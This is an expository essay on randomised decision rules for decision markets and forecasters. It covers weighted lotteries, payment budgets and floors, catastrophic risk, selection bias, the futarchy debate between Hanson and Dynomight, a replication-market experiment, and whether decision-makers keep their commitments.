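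Now suppose that the worse action has a shortfall of 10,000 units and a floor of 0.1%. The expected loss is only 10 units, but the decision-maker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 units and otherwise loses nothing.

Whether the advice is worth this loss depends on how well the decision-maker would have chosen without it. Suppose there are two actions, the forecaster knows which is better, and either wrong choice falls short by the same amount. A decision-maker whose own judgement is right 80% of the time loses 20% of the shortfall on average by acting alone. With the lottery, it loses the floor times the shortfall on average, so any floor below 20% is an improvement, before counting payments. If its own judgement is right 99% of the time, the floor must be below 1%. Decision-makers who already choose well therefore need very low floors, which make the payments erratic.

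The loss grows with the number of actions, because each one must be given a minimum probability. With two actions and a floor of 1%, the lottery picks the worse action 1% of the time. With 21 actions and the same floor, it picks something other than the best action 20% of the time. The decision-maker could bring that total back to 1% by cutting each floor to 0.05%, but would then have to multiply the scores for those actions by 2,000 instead of 100.

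The number of actions can grow quickly. A plan made up of ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, so the floor on each version's probability can't exceed about 0.1%, and a floor that high would leave the forecasts almost no influence on the choice. Describing actions loosely keeps the number down but leaves room for manipulation. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants without specifying the dish. A forecaster could still influence what the diner orders, for example by predicting a disappointing meal and so encouraging a cheap one. Listing every dish at every restaurant as a separate action prevents this. But ten restaurants with thirty dishes each make 300 actions, and with a floor of 0.1% on each, the diner would get something other than the best meal about 30% of the time.

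### The size of the payments

The probabilities cancel out of the expected payment, so changing them does not change what the decision-maker pays on average, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2011 paper. A decision-maker who cares only about averages should therefore give its preferred action as much probability as it can. The largest payment it might have to make limits how high that probability can be.

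Suppose a decision market on A and B uses the log score and opens with a forecast 50% chance of success for each. It closes with A still at 50% and B at 25%. If the decision-maker takes A, it owes the traders nothing, because the forecast for A hasn't changed. If it takes B and B fails, the traders as a group have improved the forecast and earn ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 before weighting. If B succeeds, they have made the forecast worse and owe ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.693 before weighting. The decision-maker then divides these amounts by the probability it had assigned to choosing B.

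| Chance of taking B | Loss in the chance of the good outcome | Paid to traders if B fails | Owed by traders if B succeeds | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0.131 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 4.05 | 6.93 | 0.131 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 40.5 | 69.3 | 0.131 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 405 | 693 | 0.131 |

The average holds if B's true chance of success is 25%. Each tenfold cut in the probability of choosing B cuts the loss from bad decisions tenfold and raises the possible payments tenfold. It also makes the payments more variable. Their standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 1.6 units when the probability of choosing B is 10% and 15.6 when it is 0.1%.

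Lowering the stakes doesn't solve this. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect honesty, so the decision-maker could pay one pound per unit instead of a thousand. But that would reduce the traders' expected earnings in the same proportion as the largest payment. When B has a 1% chance, the payment if B fails is about 310 times the average payment at any scale.

In an ordinary prediction market, the payments to all the traders add up to the final score minus the opening score, however many people trade. With the log score and an opening forecast of 50%, the total can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693. In a decision market, the decision-maker divides this bounded amount by an action's probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the worst-case payment has no limit if the decision rule can bring some action's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

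A fixed floor on the probability of each action limits how much the decision-maker can owe. With a 1% floor, the log score and an opening forecast of 50%, the decision-maker can never owe more than 69.3 units. Full support is not enough, because a rule can give every action some chance after every report and still let that chance shrink without limit as the reports become more extreme.

### Fitting the lottery to a budget

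A decision-maker with a fixed amount of money can work backwards from it. Let b be the budget, and let M(a) be the most that the decision-maker could owe for action a before weighting, given how far the forecast for a has moved since the market opened. After weighting, it could owe M(a)/r(a). To keep this within the budget, the probability of a must be at least

M(a) / b

After the market closes, the decision-maker uses the formula from the 2011 paper to work out the minimum probability for every action, then adds the minimums up to see how much probability is left. Chen and colleagues' *approx-max* rule gives all of the remainder to the preferred action. The average payment is the same under every rule, so for a decision-maker who cares only about averages, approx-max has the highest expected value of all the rules that fit the budget.

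In the example, M(B) is 0.405. With a budget of 4 units, B needs a probability of at least 0.405/4, or about 10%, and A gets the other 90%. With a budget of 40 units, B needs only about 1%.

With a smaller budget of 0.5 units, B would need a probability of 81%, so the decision-maker would mostly take the action it had just learned was worse. Below 0.405 units, B's minimum probability exceeds 100%, so no lottery can meet it. In general, no rule can give every action its minimum probability when the sum of the M(a) exceeds the budget, because the minimums then add up to more than one.

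The decision-maker usually has to set the budget before it knows the final forecasts. With two actions, two outcomes for each, and forecasts that start at 50% under the log score, a budget of 2 ln 2, or 1.39 units, guarantees that some lottery will fit within it, but that lottery may have to give the worse action a large chance. To be sure that the worse action never needs more than a 1% chance, the decision-maker needs a budget of 69.3 units.

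The minimum depends on how far a forecast has moved, whether up or down. If traders had pushed B down to 1% instead of 25%, M(B) would have been 0.683, and a budget of 4 would have required a 17% chance of taking B. So the more strongly the market predicts that B will fail, the more often the decision-maker must try it.

A better opening forecast can reduce this effect. If the decision-maker already suspected that B was poor and opened its market at 5%, a fall to 1% would give an M(B) of only 0.041, and B would need only a 1% chance of being chosen. The low opening forecast makes M(B) larger if B turns out to be good, since a rise from 5% to 50% gives an M(B) of 2.3, but the decision-maker is then more likely to want to take B anyway. It therefore helps to include whatever the decision-maker already knows in the opening forecasts.

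If a forecast hasn't moved, as with A in the example, the formula gives a minimum of zero. That does no harm when the action is the preferred one and gets the remaining probability. For any other action, the decision-maker has to add a small positive minimum to preserve full support.

This case is also an exception to the claim that the worst-case payment has no limit. Under approx-max, B's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero if B's closing forecast is close enough to its opening one, but the payment stays within the budget because the amount to be divided shrinks along with the probability. The payment grows without limit only if the probability can approach zero while the forecast stays some distance from where it opened, as happens when the decision-maker imitates the max rule ever more closely.

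The budget covers only what the decision-maker owes the traders as a group, and their debts to one another can be much larger. Suppose one trader moves B from 50% to 25% and a second moves it back to 49%. Because the net move is tiny, a budget of 4 allows B a probability as low as 0.5%. If the lottery picks B and B succeeds, the first trader owes 140 units and the second is due 136. The decision-maker keeps about 4 units if the first trader pays. If the first trader can't, the decision-maker must find 136 units for the second or break its promise. Setting a fixed minimum probability alongside the formula limits these debts. A minimum of 5% would reduce the first trader's debt to 14 units.

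### Who carries the risk

These debts matter because a forecaster who can't be made to pay for a bad forecast has less reason to avoid one. The usual safeguard is to hold deposits from both sides that cover the worst case. In their 2021 paper on securities, Wang and Pfeiffer show that the form of the market determines whose deposit has to grow when the floor falls.

In their example, the market uses the log score and opens with a 50% chance of success for each of two actions. A forecaster moves the first to 88% and the second to 27%. Under the weighted score, both sides may owe money. If the forecaster makes the same forecasts by buying securities instead, it pays about 2.05 units at the start and can't lose more than that. The decision-maker then carries the risk, because it owes the enlarged payouts on unlikely actions. If the forecaster sells securities to the decision-maker, the decision-maker's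 loss is capped and the forecaster carries the risk. The table gives the worst losses when the lottery picks the second action 10% or 1% of the time.

| How the forecaster reports | Forecaster's worst loss (10%) | Forecaster's worst loss (1%) | Decision-maker's worst loss (10%) | Decision-maker's worst loss (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 6.2 | 62 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Only buying securities | 2.05 | 2.05 | 7.9 | 98 |
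| Only selling securities | 9.1 | 99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In every row, at least one side's worst loss grows roughly tenfold when the probability falls from 10% to 1%. Buying is the most familiar arrangement and probably the easiest way to attract traders, but it is also the hardest to budget for, because the decision-maker can't know in advance how many securities people will buy. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that no finite initial deposit is guaranteed to cover the resulting debts.

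They suggest bringing in an insurer, who sells the decision-maker bundles containing one security on each possible outcome of an action. A bundle on the second action, which the lottery has a 1% chance of picking, costs one unit and pays 100 if the lottery picks that action, whatever the outcome. In the example, buying two bundles on the first action and one on the second reduces the decision-maker's worst loss from 98 units to 0.95. The insurer collects 3 units and owes 100 if the lottery picks the second action.

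The insurer doesn't need to know about the actions, because its losses depend only on the draw. At these prices it breaks even on average. Wang and Pfeiffer doubt that anyone would provide the service for nothing, but they think a small fee could be worth paying, because the decision-maker could then set a lower floor. The fee would have to cover the insurer's cost of keeping 97 units available.

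### Choosing the floor

If risk cost nothing, there would be no best floor, because the decision-maker could always do slightly better on average by lowering it. But keeping money in reserve has a cost, which can be weighed against the loss from taking worse actions. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes two actions, a reserve large enough for the worst payment and a decision-maker who cares only about average costs.

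Let f be the probability of the worse action, L its shortfall, M the largest payment before weighting and c the cost of holding one unit of reserve until the outcome is known. The decision-maker must hold M/f in reserve, so the combined cost is

f × L + c × M / f

The first part rises with f and the second falls. Their sum is lowest where the two parts are equal, at

f = √(cM / L)

Suppose a success is worth £200,000 and B's chance of success is 25 percentage points lower than A's, so L is £50,000. If each score unit is worth £1,000, M is about £405. If reserves cost 5%, the best floor is then about 2%. The decision-maker holds about £20,000 in reserve at a cost of about £1,000, and expects to lose another £1,000 from taking B.

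| Chance of taking B | Expected loss from taking B | Cost of reserves | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5,000 | £200 | £5,200 |
| 4% | £2,000 | £510 | £2,510 |
| 2% | £1,000 | £1,010 | £2,010 |
| 1% | £500 | £2,030 | £2,530 |
| 0.1% | £50 | £20,270 | £20,320 |

The floor doesn't have to be exact, since halving or doubling the best value raises the combined cost by only a quarter. But a floor twenty times too high or too low makes the combined cost ten times as high. Decisions with slow results need higher floors, because the reserve is tied up for longer. If the outcome takes three years to appear and c is therefore 15%, the best floor rises to about 3.5%.

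If L is less than four times cM, the formula gives a best floor above one half. The stakes are then so small compared with the payments that the decision-maker might as well toss a coin or leave the forecaster unpaid.

With more actions, a single reserve can cover all of them, because the lottery picks only one. Suppose there are 20 worse actions, each with the same shortfall and the same largest payment as B. The best floor for each is about 0.45%, so the lottery has a 9% chance of picking one of them, compared with 2% when B was the only worse action. The combined cost rises from about £2,000 to about £9,000. The decision-maker also pays for 20 improved forecasts on average instead of one.

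The best floor falls more slowly than the shortfall L grows. If L is a hundred times as large, the best floor is a tenth as high. The expected loss from bad draws is therefore ten times as large even after the decision-maker lowers the floor, and so is the cost of reserves.

### Catastrophic and unbounded losses

Suppose B's shortfall is £50 billion and everything else stays the same. The best floor is now about 1 in 50,000. Holding about £20 million in reserve costs the decision-maker £1 million, and it expects to lose another £1 million from the small chance of taking B. It incurs these costs to get a forecast for which it pays £131 on average. B still matters despite its tiny probability, because almost everything the decision-maker stands to lose comes from the one draw in 50,000 that selects it.

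Uncertainty about the shortfall makes this problem worse. If a decision-maker is 99% sure that the shortfall is £50,000 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is £50 billion, the expected shortfall is about £500 million. A decision-maker who set the floor using the £50,000 figure would understate the expected loss by a factor of about 10,000.

The expected shortfall can be infinite. Suppose an action has a one-half chance of causing 2 units of harm, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite, and it stays infinite even when multiplied by a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing the action. Under the expected-loss formula, every lottery that includes this action is equally bad, so the formula can't help set the floor.

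Some decision-makers refuse, with good reason, to accept any chance of taking a disastrous action, however small. Averages are a sensible guide when gains and losses can offset one another over many decisions, but no gain can offset a loss that leaves nobody able to continue. The risk also grows with repetition. A decision-maker who gives the worst action a 0.1% chance in each of a thousand separate decisions has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. Anyone who acts might cause a disaster by accident, but a decision-maker who uses the lottery accepts that risk deliberately, to give a forecaster a reason to be honest, and the people harmed may have had no say.

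The refusal is not necessarily inconsistent, either. A decision-maker could rank actions by their chance of catastrophe and consider everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Hudson notes that such *lexicographic* preferences satisfy the independence axiom, a standard condition of rational choice. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third does not reverse the order.

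The first problem with refusal is that no action is perfectly safe. If every available action has some chance of catastrophe, a decision-maker with lexicographic preferences must choose the one with the lowest chance, even when the difference is one in a trillion and the other action would save thousands of lives, which few people would accept. The decision-maker could instead ignore any risk below a threshold, such as one in a billion, but a thousand ignored risks of that size add up to one in a million. The threshold doesn't make the lottery practical either, because at a floor of one in a billion the decision-maker would have to multiply scores by a billion, which in the A/B example would require a budget of about 400 million units.

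Refusing the lottery may not reduce the risk either. Under the max rule, a lone forecaster may again gain by favouring predictable actions, and a disaster can be very predictable. In Hudson's words, "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". If manipulated forecasts led the decision-maker to the catastrophic action once in 500 decisions, and the lottery picked it once in 50,000, someone who wanted above all to avoid catastrophe should choose the lottery.

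This last argument is strong only if the max rule and the lottery are the only options, and often they aren't. The decision-maker may be able to act without the forecaster's advice, or to rule out the catastrophic action before asking for any forecasts. The decision-maker then has to justify the lottery's risk against an alternative in which nobody would take that action. In a long series of similar decisions where the possible loss is large but recoverable, the average is a reasonable guide and a low floor can be worthwhile. If the loss is irreversible or has no known limit, adjusting the floor is the wrong remedy, because any floor high enough to keep the payments affordable leaves a risk that the decision-maker could have avoided by excluding the action.

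## Randomising only some decisions

The lotteries described so far apply to every decision. Other versions limit the harm by randomising only occasionally, or only in a direction that does little damage. Most were proposed to fix a different fault in decision markets, which Hanson calls *decision selection bias*. The forecasters and traders in the earlier examples misreport because they gain from it, but selection bias can make prices misleading even when everyone reports honestly, because the decision will depend on information that the traders don't have.

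### Honest prices that mislead

Hanson's 2025 post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the problem using a company that runs a decision market on whether to keep or dismiss its chief executive. The traders know only the range of possible share prices, but the board will know the actual values when it decides. Traders in the "keep" market therefore average only over cases where keeping is better, and traders in the "dismiss" market do the same for dismissal. In Hanson's example, the resulting prices favour keeping the chief executive, although dismissal is better given what the traders know.

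For example, suppose a share will be worth £85 if the chief executive goes, and either £100 or £60, with equal probability, if the chief executive stays. The board will learn which of the two it would be before deciding, so it will keep the chief executive in the £100 case and dismiss them in the £60 case.

| | Keep | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Average value on the traders' information | £80 | £85 |
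| Honest market price | £100 | £85 |

A bet in the "keep" market counts only if the board has had good news, so £100 is the right price. The prices do no harm if the board gets its news, but if the news never arrives and the board relies on the market instead, it will keep a chief executive it should dismiss.

Hanson built his example as a worst case and thinks the bias is rare overall. He had listed it as a potential problem in the slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. He usually proposes remedies other than a lottery. The board can tell traders what it knows or let insiders trade, and it can announce that a decision is imminent so that traders don't expect more news before it.

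Inverse-probability weighting also removes the bias if the board divides by the probability it used after seeing its private information. Suppose the board keeps the chief executive with 90% probability after good news and 10% after bad. The average share price when the chief executive stays is then £96. After the division, each £60 result counts nine times as much as each £100 result. This exactly offsets the fact that £60 results are nine times rarer, so the best forecast is £80 again. But this method requires the board to hold a lottery every time.

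### Letting dice decide occasionally

In a 2006 article, Hanson proposed a lottery that rarely takes effect. The decision-maker rolls two dice. If both show a one, a coin toss determines whether the policy changes. Otherwise the decision-maker chooses freely. The relevant prices are conditional on both the double one and the result of the toss.

A double one has a probability of 1/36, so each of the two actions has at least a 1/72 chance, whatever the market forecasts. Suppose that the decision-maker pays the forecaster only after a double one, and multiplies the ordinary score by k. The forecaster's expected payment is

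k × (1/72) × (expected score for A + expected score for B)

The forecaster's expected score doesn't depend on the chance that the decision-maker would ordinarily choose A or B, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing that choice. The coin flip is also independent of the board's private information, so in the example of the chief executive, the prices conditional on the coin's result would be £80 and £85.

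Honesty is already the best policy when k is 1, but only by a small margin. In the A/B example, a forecaster who reports A at just below 25% loses 0.144 when A's forecast counts. With a 1/72 chance of that, the expected loss is 0.002, which is unlikely to make anyone take much care. Setting k to 72 restores the full incentive.

The dice scheme is a form of inverse-probability weighting, but it spreads the payments differently. Suppose a decision-maker who normally prefers A used the weighted lottery with a floor of 1/72 instead. Under either scheme, it would take B an average of once in 72 decisions, at an expected loss of about 0.0035 in the chance of success. The weighted lottery would multiply B's score by 72 and leave A's almost unchanged. The dice scheme multiplies both scores by 72 but pays nothing 35 times out of 36, so the forecaster's income is much more erratic for the same expected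 loss. In return, the decision-maker never has to state the probabilities behind its ordinary choice, which is useful if that choice comes from a boardroom discussion rather than a formula.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) describes the same scheme with a twenty-sided die in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Nineteen faces cancel all bets, and the twentieth leads to a coin toss, so each action has at least a 1/40 chance. Dynomight also suggests applying the idea to research funding. A funder would collect proposals for a hundred expensive trials, open a market on the result of each, and fund 5% of them at random to settle those markets. It would then use the forecasts for the remaining trials to choose more to fund. This lottery is fairly harmless because all the trials were worth considering.

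*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* reduces the chance of a random decision to 0.1%. (*Futarchy* is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) A sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would have to offer $10 million, because the offer would count only one time in a thousand. An insurer might provide the $10 million for about $10,010. Readers objected that somebody would still have to tie up money that could earn 5% elsewhere. One reader suggested running a thousand markets together and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. Traders could then use the same money in every market and the sponsor wouldn't need an insurer, but the scheme would require a thousand decisions.

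Another reader worried that manipulation would become cheap, because a manipulator's bets would almost always be cancelled. The reply was that everyone's stakes rise a thousandfold, so the expected loss from a bad bet stays the same. This works only if the manipulator can pay a loss a thousand times as large as usual.

According to the same discussion, the random branch doesn't have to give every action an equal chance, and an action that already looks terrible can get a very small one. The decision-maker must set these chances without looking at the market prices, or traders could again influence which forecasts get checked.

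Some decisions are close to random without anyone randomising them. Hanson has suggested election markets whose bets count only if the vote is almost tied, when the winner is close to random. Dynomight points out that a near-tie can have effects of its own. If one candidate tends to dispute close results, for instance, the market's forecasts would include the unrest that follows a disputed election, and that candidate would do less damage after a clear result.

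### Rejecting 5% of the accepted proposals

In his 2025 post, Hanson says that conditioning on random decisions should be very effective but seems expensive. He points out that randomly dropping a change the decision-maker wanted is much cheaper than randomly making one it didn't want. So he suggests that a futarchy system reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. If an accepted proposal is worth £100,000 on average, this costs £5,000 per proposal, and nobody has to adopt a proposal that the market expects to be disastrous.

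However, the rule does not have full support, because a proposal that the market forecasts to be worse than the status quo is never adopted, and so that forecast is never checked. Suppose A is now a proposal with a 50% chance of success and B is the status quo, with a 25% chance. A lone forecaster paid by the plain log score expects −0.687 from an honest report, since A goes ahead 95% of the time. If it reports A at 20% instead, A is certain to be rejected and the forecaster expects −0.562. The lie gains 0.124, compared with 0.131 without random rejection.

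Traders face a similar temptation. Suppose a trader agrees with the market about proposal A but thinks the status quo has a 35% chance of success, while the market price is 25%. Correcting that price is worth 0.02 on the quadratic score if A is rejected and nothing if it goes ahead. An honest trader therefore expects 0.001, while a trader who also lowers A's price until the system rejects it expects the full 0.02. Dividing the payment by the probability of rejection removes this advantage, because the honest trader then expects 0.02 as well. But the last person to trade can still push A's price below the status quo's with no expected loss, because the false trade is certain to be void. Anyone who dislikes A for other reasons can therefore block it without losing anything.

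Random rejection protects the forecast for the status quo, because the decision-maker can check it whenever a proposal the market favours is randomly rejected. Someone who makes the status quo look worse than it is, to get a bad proposal adopted, has a one-in-twenty chance of being exposed. If the score is weighted suitably, that chance is enough to deter a forecaster who cares only about the score.

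A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. The chief executive example suggests that it would. Suppose the proposal is to dismiss the chief executive, and there are 1,000 such cases. The board keeps the chief executive 500 times after good news and decides on dismissal the other 500 times, but random rejection reverses 25 of those dismissals. The average share price across the 525 cases in which the chief executive stays is about £98. Random rejection has barely moved the price from £100, but the traders should be giving £80.

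If only the random rejections count, the price falls to £60. That is too low as a general estimate, because the board rejects at random only when it has had bad news. But the £85 price for dismissal also comes from cases with bad news, so the comparison is fair. The two prices correctly show that dismissal gains £25 when the board wants it. To get the £80 figure, the company would have to pick 5% of all proposals for rejection before the board saw any news, and make the bets conditional on that draw. Hanson acknowledges that the estimate for adopting a proposal could still be biased.

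### Can prices show what a decision would cause?

In June 2025, Dynomight published a broader attack on futarchy, claiming it had a "fundamental flaw". *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the argument that followed. Dynomight argues that a conditional price estimates what will happen in the cases where someone takes an action, which can differ from what the action would cause. Dynomight's 2022 post gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect. If rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding the treaty, a market would correctly forecast higher emissions with it than without it.

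Hanson had argued that the problem goes away if the market itself makes the decision. Dynomight disagreed and offered a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). When trading ends, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Trades on the other coin are cancelled.

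A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which way it always lands before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and revealed which kind of coin B was a day before the close. Before the reveal, B's price was far above A's, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

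Dynomight then described a version in which they could be wrong at the close too. Each day has a 1-in-30 chance of ending the market and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing B's nature, so either event is equally likely to come first. Let U be the value of a B contract before either happens. If the market ends first, the contract pays 59 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, it pays $1 with 59% probability and otherwise refunds the price, U. So

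U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

which gives about 74 cents. If the market ends first, the decision-maker flips B, the worse coin. The harm here is only one percentage point, but it could be much larger. By the same formula, B would still cost more than A if its chance of being the good coin were just 43%.

Dynomight also claimed to prove that no system of payouts can solve the problem. Suppose a market cancels all bets on a project if the final price falls below some threshold. Two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of staying above the threshold, and that the project would then succeed 70% of the time. If the price falls below it, one trader thinks the project would succeed 10% of the time and the other thinks 40%, so their overall estimates are 40% and 55%. Neither trader gets paid if the price falls below the threshold, so no payout can induce them to bid differently.

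The argument is sound and closely resembles Chen and colleagues' proof that every action needs some chance of being chosen. Both assume that a price below the threshold is certain to cancel the bets. Dynomight's 2022 post had already shown how to avoid this by using inverse-probability weighting again. The decision-maker always goes ahead if the price is above the threshold, and goes ahead one time in ten if it is below, with stakes ten times as large. Dynomight accepts that randomisation works but objects to its drawbacks.

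In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices, but replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He advises avoiding that order. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the decision-maker can hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with options for coin A, coin B and waiting. In the coin example, if waiting costs nothing, it is worth about 84 cents, because the decision-maker can later flip B if it proves to be the good coin and A if it doesn't.

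The two sides therefore agree on most of the theory. They differ on how often a decision-maker can avoid learning anything between the final price and the decision. That seems feasible for a rule that reads prices over a few minutes and acts on them automatically. It is much harder for a board that discusses the prices and then uses its own judgement, since the discussion may bring out new information. Hanson's timing advice also doesn't address strategic lying. The lone forecaster in the earlier example has an incentive to lie about A even though no new information arrives after its report.

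### Forecasting the price on the eve of the decision

On 30 January 2026, Hanson added a note to his 2025 post saying that the blogger Scott Alexander thought he had a solution. Earlier that month, in *Mantic Monday*, Alexander had proposed keeping the ordinary conditional markets and adding a second set, in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be on the day before the decision.

His example is a US presidential election. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil beforehand, which would help both the economy and the Republican candidate. With or without oil, a Democratic president would raise GDP by three percentage points more than a Republican would. The Democrat has a 50% chance of winning without an oil strike and a 10% chance with one.

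| | Republican | Democrat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional price today | 3.9% | 5.3% | 1.4 points |
| Forecast of the election-eve price | 3.25% | 6.25% | 3 points |

The new markets pay out regardless of who wins, so their traders average over the oil and no-oil cases with the same weights for both candidates. This keeps the effects of the oil from being attributed to the Republican, as they are in the ordinary markets.

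The method depends on the election-eve prices being right, and Alexander acknowledges that they may be wrong if voters know things that traders don't. For example, many people might notice their own finances improving, and vote accordingly, before any statistics show it. In Bailey's coin experiment, bets on the closing prices would average 60 cents for A and 59 for B, which is the correct order. In Dynomight's second version, B would close at 74 cents half the time and at $1 or nothing the rest of the time. That averages about 67 cents, so bets on the closing prices would still favour the wrong coin.

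Alexander's proposal would not stop strategic lying either. If a trader could profit by distorting the election-eve price, an honest forecast of that price would include the distortion. The proposal is better understood as a way to find out early what the prices in Hanson's last-minute market would be, without holding a lottery.

### A market that did randomise

At least one real decision market has used a lottery with weighted payments. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues asked 162 social scientists to bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The market ran for two weeks in November 2021, and each trader started with tokens worth $50. The researchers had promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest. They also drew two of the remaining 17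 at random, so every study had some chance of selection.

A correct share in one of the 24 studies chosen by price paid one token. Two more studies were drawn at random from a pool of 17, so each had a 2/17 chance of selection, and a correct share in either of the two drawn paid the inverse of that chance, 17/2 or 8.5 tokens.

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest market prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The correlation between prices and results was about 0.5, which Holzmeister and colleagues call suggestive evidence because they repeated only 26 studies. A survey of the same people before the market opened predicted the results almost as well.

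The experiment shows that researchers can run such a lottery and pay what they promised. It provides no evidence that the lottery made anyone more honest, because there was no comparison market without one. The conditions were also unusually easy, since an unlucky draw meant only repeating a study of moderate interest, and no payment had to be multiplied by more than 8.5. No company or government appears to have used such a lottery for a decision it cared about getting right. Hanson writes that he hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to choose actions from conditional prices, because human behaviour is too complex for theory to settle the question.

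## Will the decision-maker follow a bad draw?

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker takes whichever action the lottery picks. Once the forecasts are in, it has little reason to do so. Events happen in this order:

1. The decision-maker announces a lottery and promises to obey it.
2. The forecaster reports a conditional forecast for every action.
3. The decision-maker reads the forecasts and sees which action it prefers.
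4. The lottery picks an action.
5. The decision-maker takes that action, or breaks its promise and takes the one it prefers.

The decision-maker benefits from the promise at step 2 but has to keep it at step 5. By then it already has the forecasts, and obeying an unwelcome draw can't improve them. A forecaster who expects the decision-maker to refuse will conclude that nobody will ever test its forecasts about the unwelcome actions. It will assume the decision-maker is using the max rule, whatever rule was announced, and can gain by lying just as it could without a lottery.

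Chen and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal in 2011. In their example of the two developers, the project manager has to risk hiring the slower one to get honest forecasts. They call this "simply not credible behavior", because managers prefer faster developers, and they expect that decision markets will need a more credible mechanism before they can be used in practice. Their 2014 article calls the risk only "possibly noncredible". Hudson raises the same objection in the context of AI forecasters, writing that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random.

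Economists call this kind of problem *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect them once the houses are built. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments can do better by binding themselves to rules than by choosing the best policy at each moment.

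Most of mechanism design assumes that whoever sets the rules will follow them. In 2001, Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz dropped that assumption and found that a designer who can't commit may have to settle for a mechanism in which the other party tells the truth only some of the time.

### Following only some of the draws

A decision-maker may obey some unwelcome draws and refuse others. Its *follow-through* is the probability that it takes an unwelcome action once the lottery has picked it. Let r(a) be the announced probability of action a, by which the decision-maker divides the score, and let t(a) be the true probability of taking a. The forecaster's expected payment is then

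Σ [t(a) / r(a)] × (expected score for a)

If the two probabilities are equal for every action, all the weights are one and the earlier proof of honesty applies. If they differ for any action, some weights must be above one and others below, because both sets of probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the decision-maker in the A/B example announces the 90/10 rule with log scores, but refuses half of the unwelcome draws and takes the preferred action instead. The true probabilities are then 95% for the preferred action and 5% for the other, which gives them weights of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. An honest forecaster has an expected score of −1.013. The forecaster's best lie is to report both actions at about 33%, with B very slightly higher, which raises the expected score to about −0.987. This lie reduces the decision-maker's chance of the good outcome from 49% to 26%.

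The table repeats the calculation for other levels of follow-through. Its figures illustrate the formula for one pair of actions and are not measurements of anyone's behaviour.

| Follow-through | Weight on the better-looking action | Weight on the other action | Expected payment for honesty | Best payment from making B look better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.255 | −1.323 |
| 75% | 1.03 | 0.75 | −1.134 | −1.157 |
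| 50% | 1.06 | 0.50 | −1.013 | −0.987 |
| 25% | 1.08 | 0.25 | −0.891 | −0.811 |
| 0% | 1.11 | 0.00 | −0.770 | −0.625 |

In this example, the forecaster stays honest as long as the decision-maker obeys at least about 63% of the unwelcome draws. This threshold rises as the actions become more alike. If A's true chance of success were 30% instead of 50%, the decision-maker would have to obey about 94% of them. If the decision-maker obeys less than 100%, the forecaster can gain by lying about some pairs of sufficiently similar actions. Such lies do little damage, since the decision-maker loses little by confusing two nearly equally good actions.

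The forecaster still has an incentive to be honest if the decision-maker admits that it won't follow every draw. A decision-maker who knows that it will obey only half of the unwelcome draws can announce a 95/5 lottery and divide by 95% and 5%. The weights then return to one, although the score for the unlikely action is twice as large as before. The forecaster's incentives are distorted when the decision-maker overstates how often it will obey. In practice the true rate is hard to state, because the decision-maker is likely to obey mildly unwelcome draws and refuse terrible ones.

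### People who don't know their own probabilities

The same formula applies when a decision-maker uses no lottery and instead estimates how likely it was to choose each action. A board might estimate that it had a 10% chance of choosing the project that looked worse, and divide the score by 10% when it does choose that project. Hudson points out that the method requires exact probabilities, which people may not know. If the board's true chance of choosing the project was 5%, the weights are again 1.06 and 0.5, and the forecaster has the same reason to lie as if the board had broken a promise.

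Mistakes about the probabilities of unlikely actions matter most. An error of five percentage points changes the weight of a 90% action by about 6%, but can halve or double the weight of an unlikely one.

The board may instead err in the other direction, stating a 5% chance of taking the worse-looking action but taking it 10% of the time. That action then has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 0.95, so the forecaster wants the more predictable action to look worse. This is harmless in the A/B example, where honest reports already make the more predictable action, B, look worse. But if A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%, A is the more predictable action. Honest reports then score −1.654, while reporting both at about 80%, with B slightly higher, scores −1.460. This misreport lowers the chance of success from 87% to 63%.

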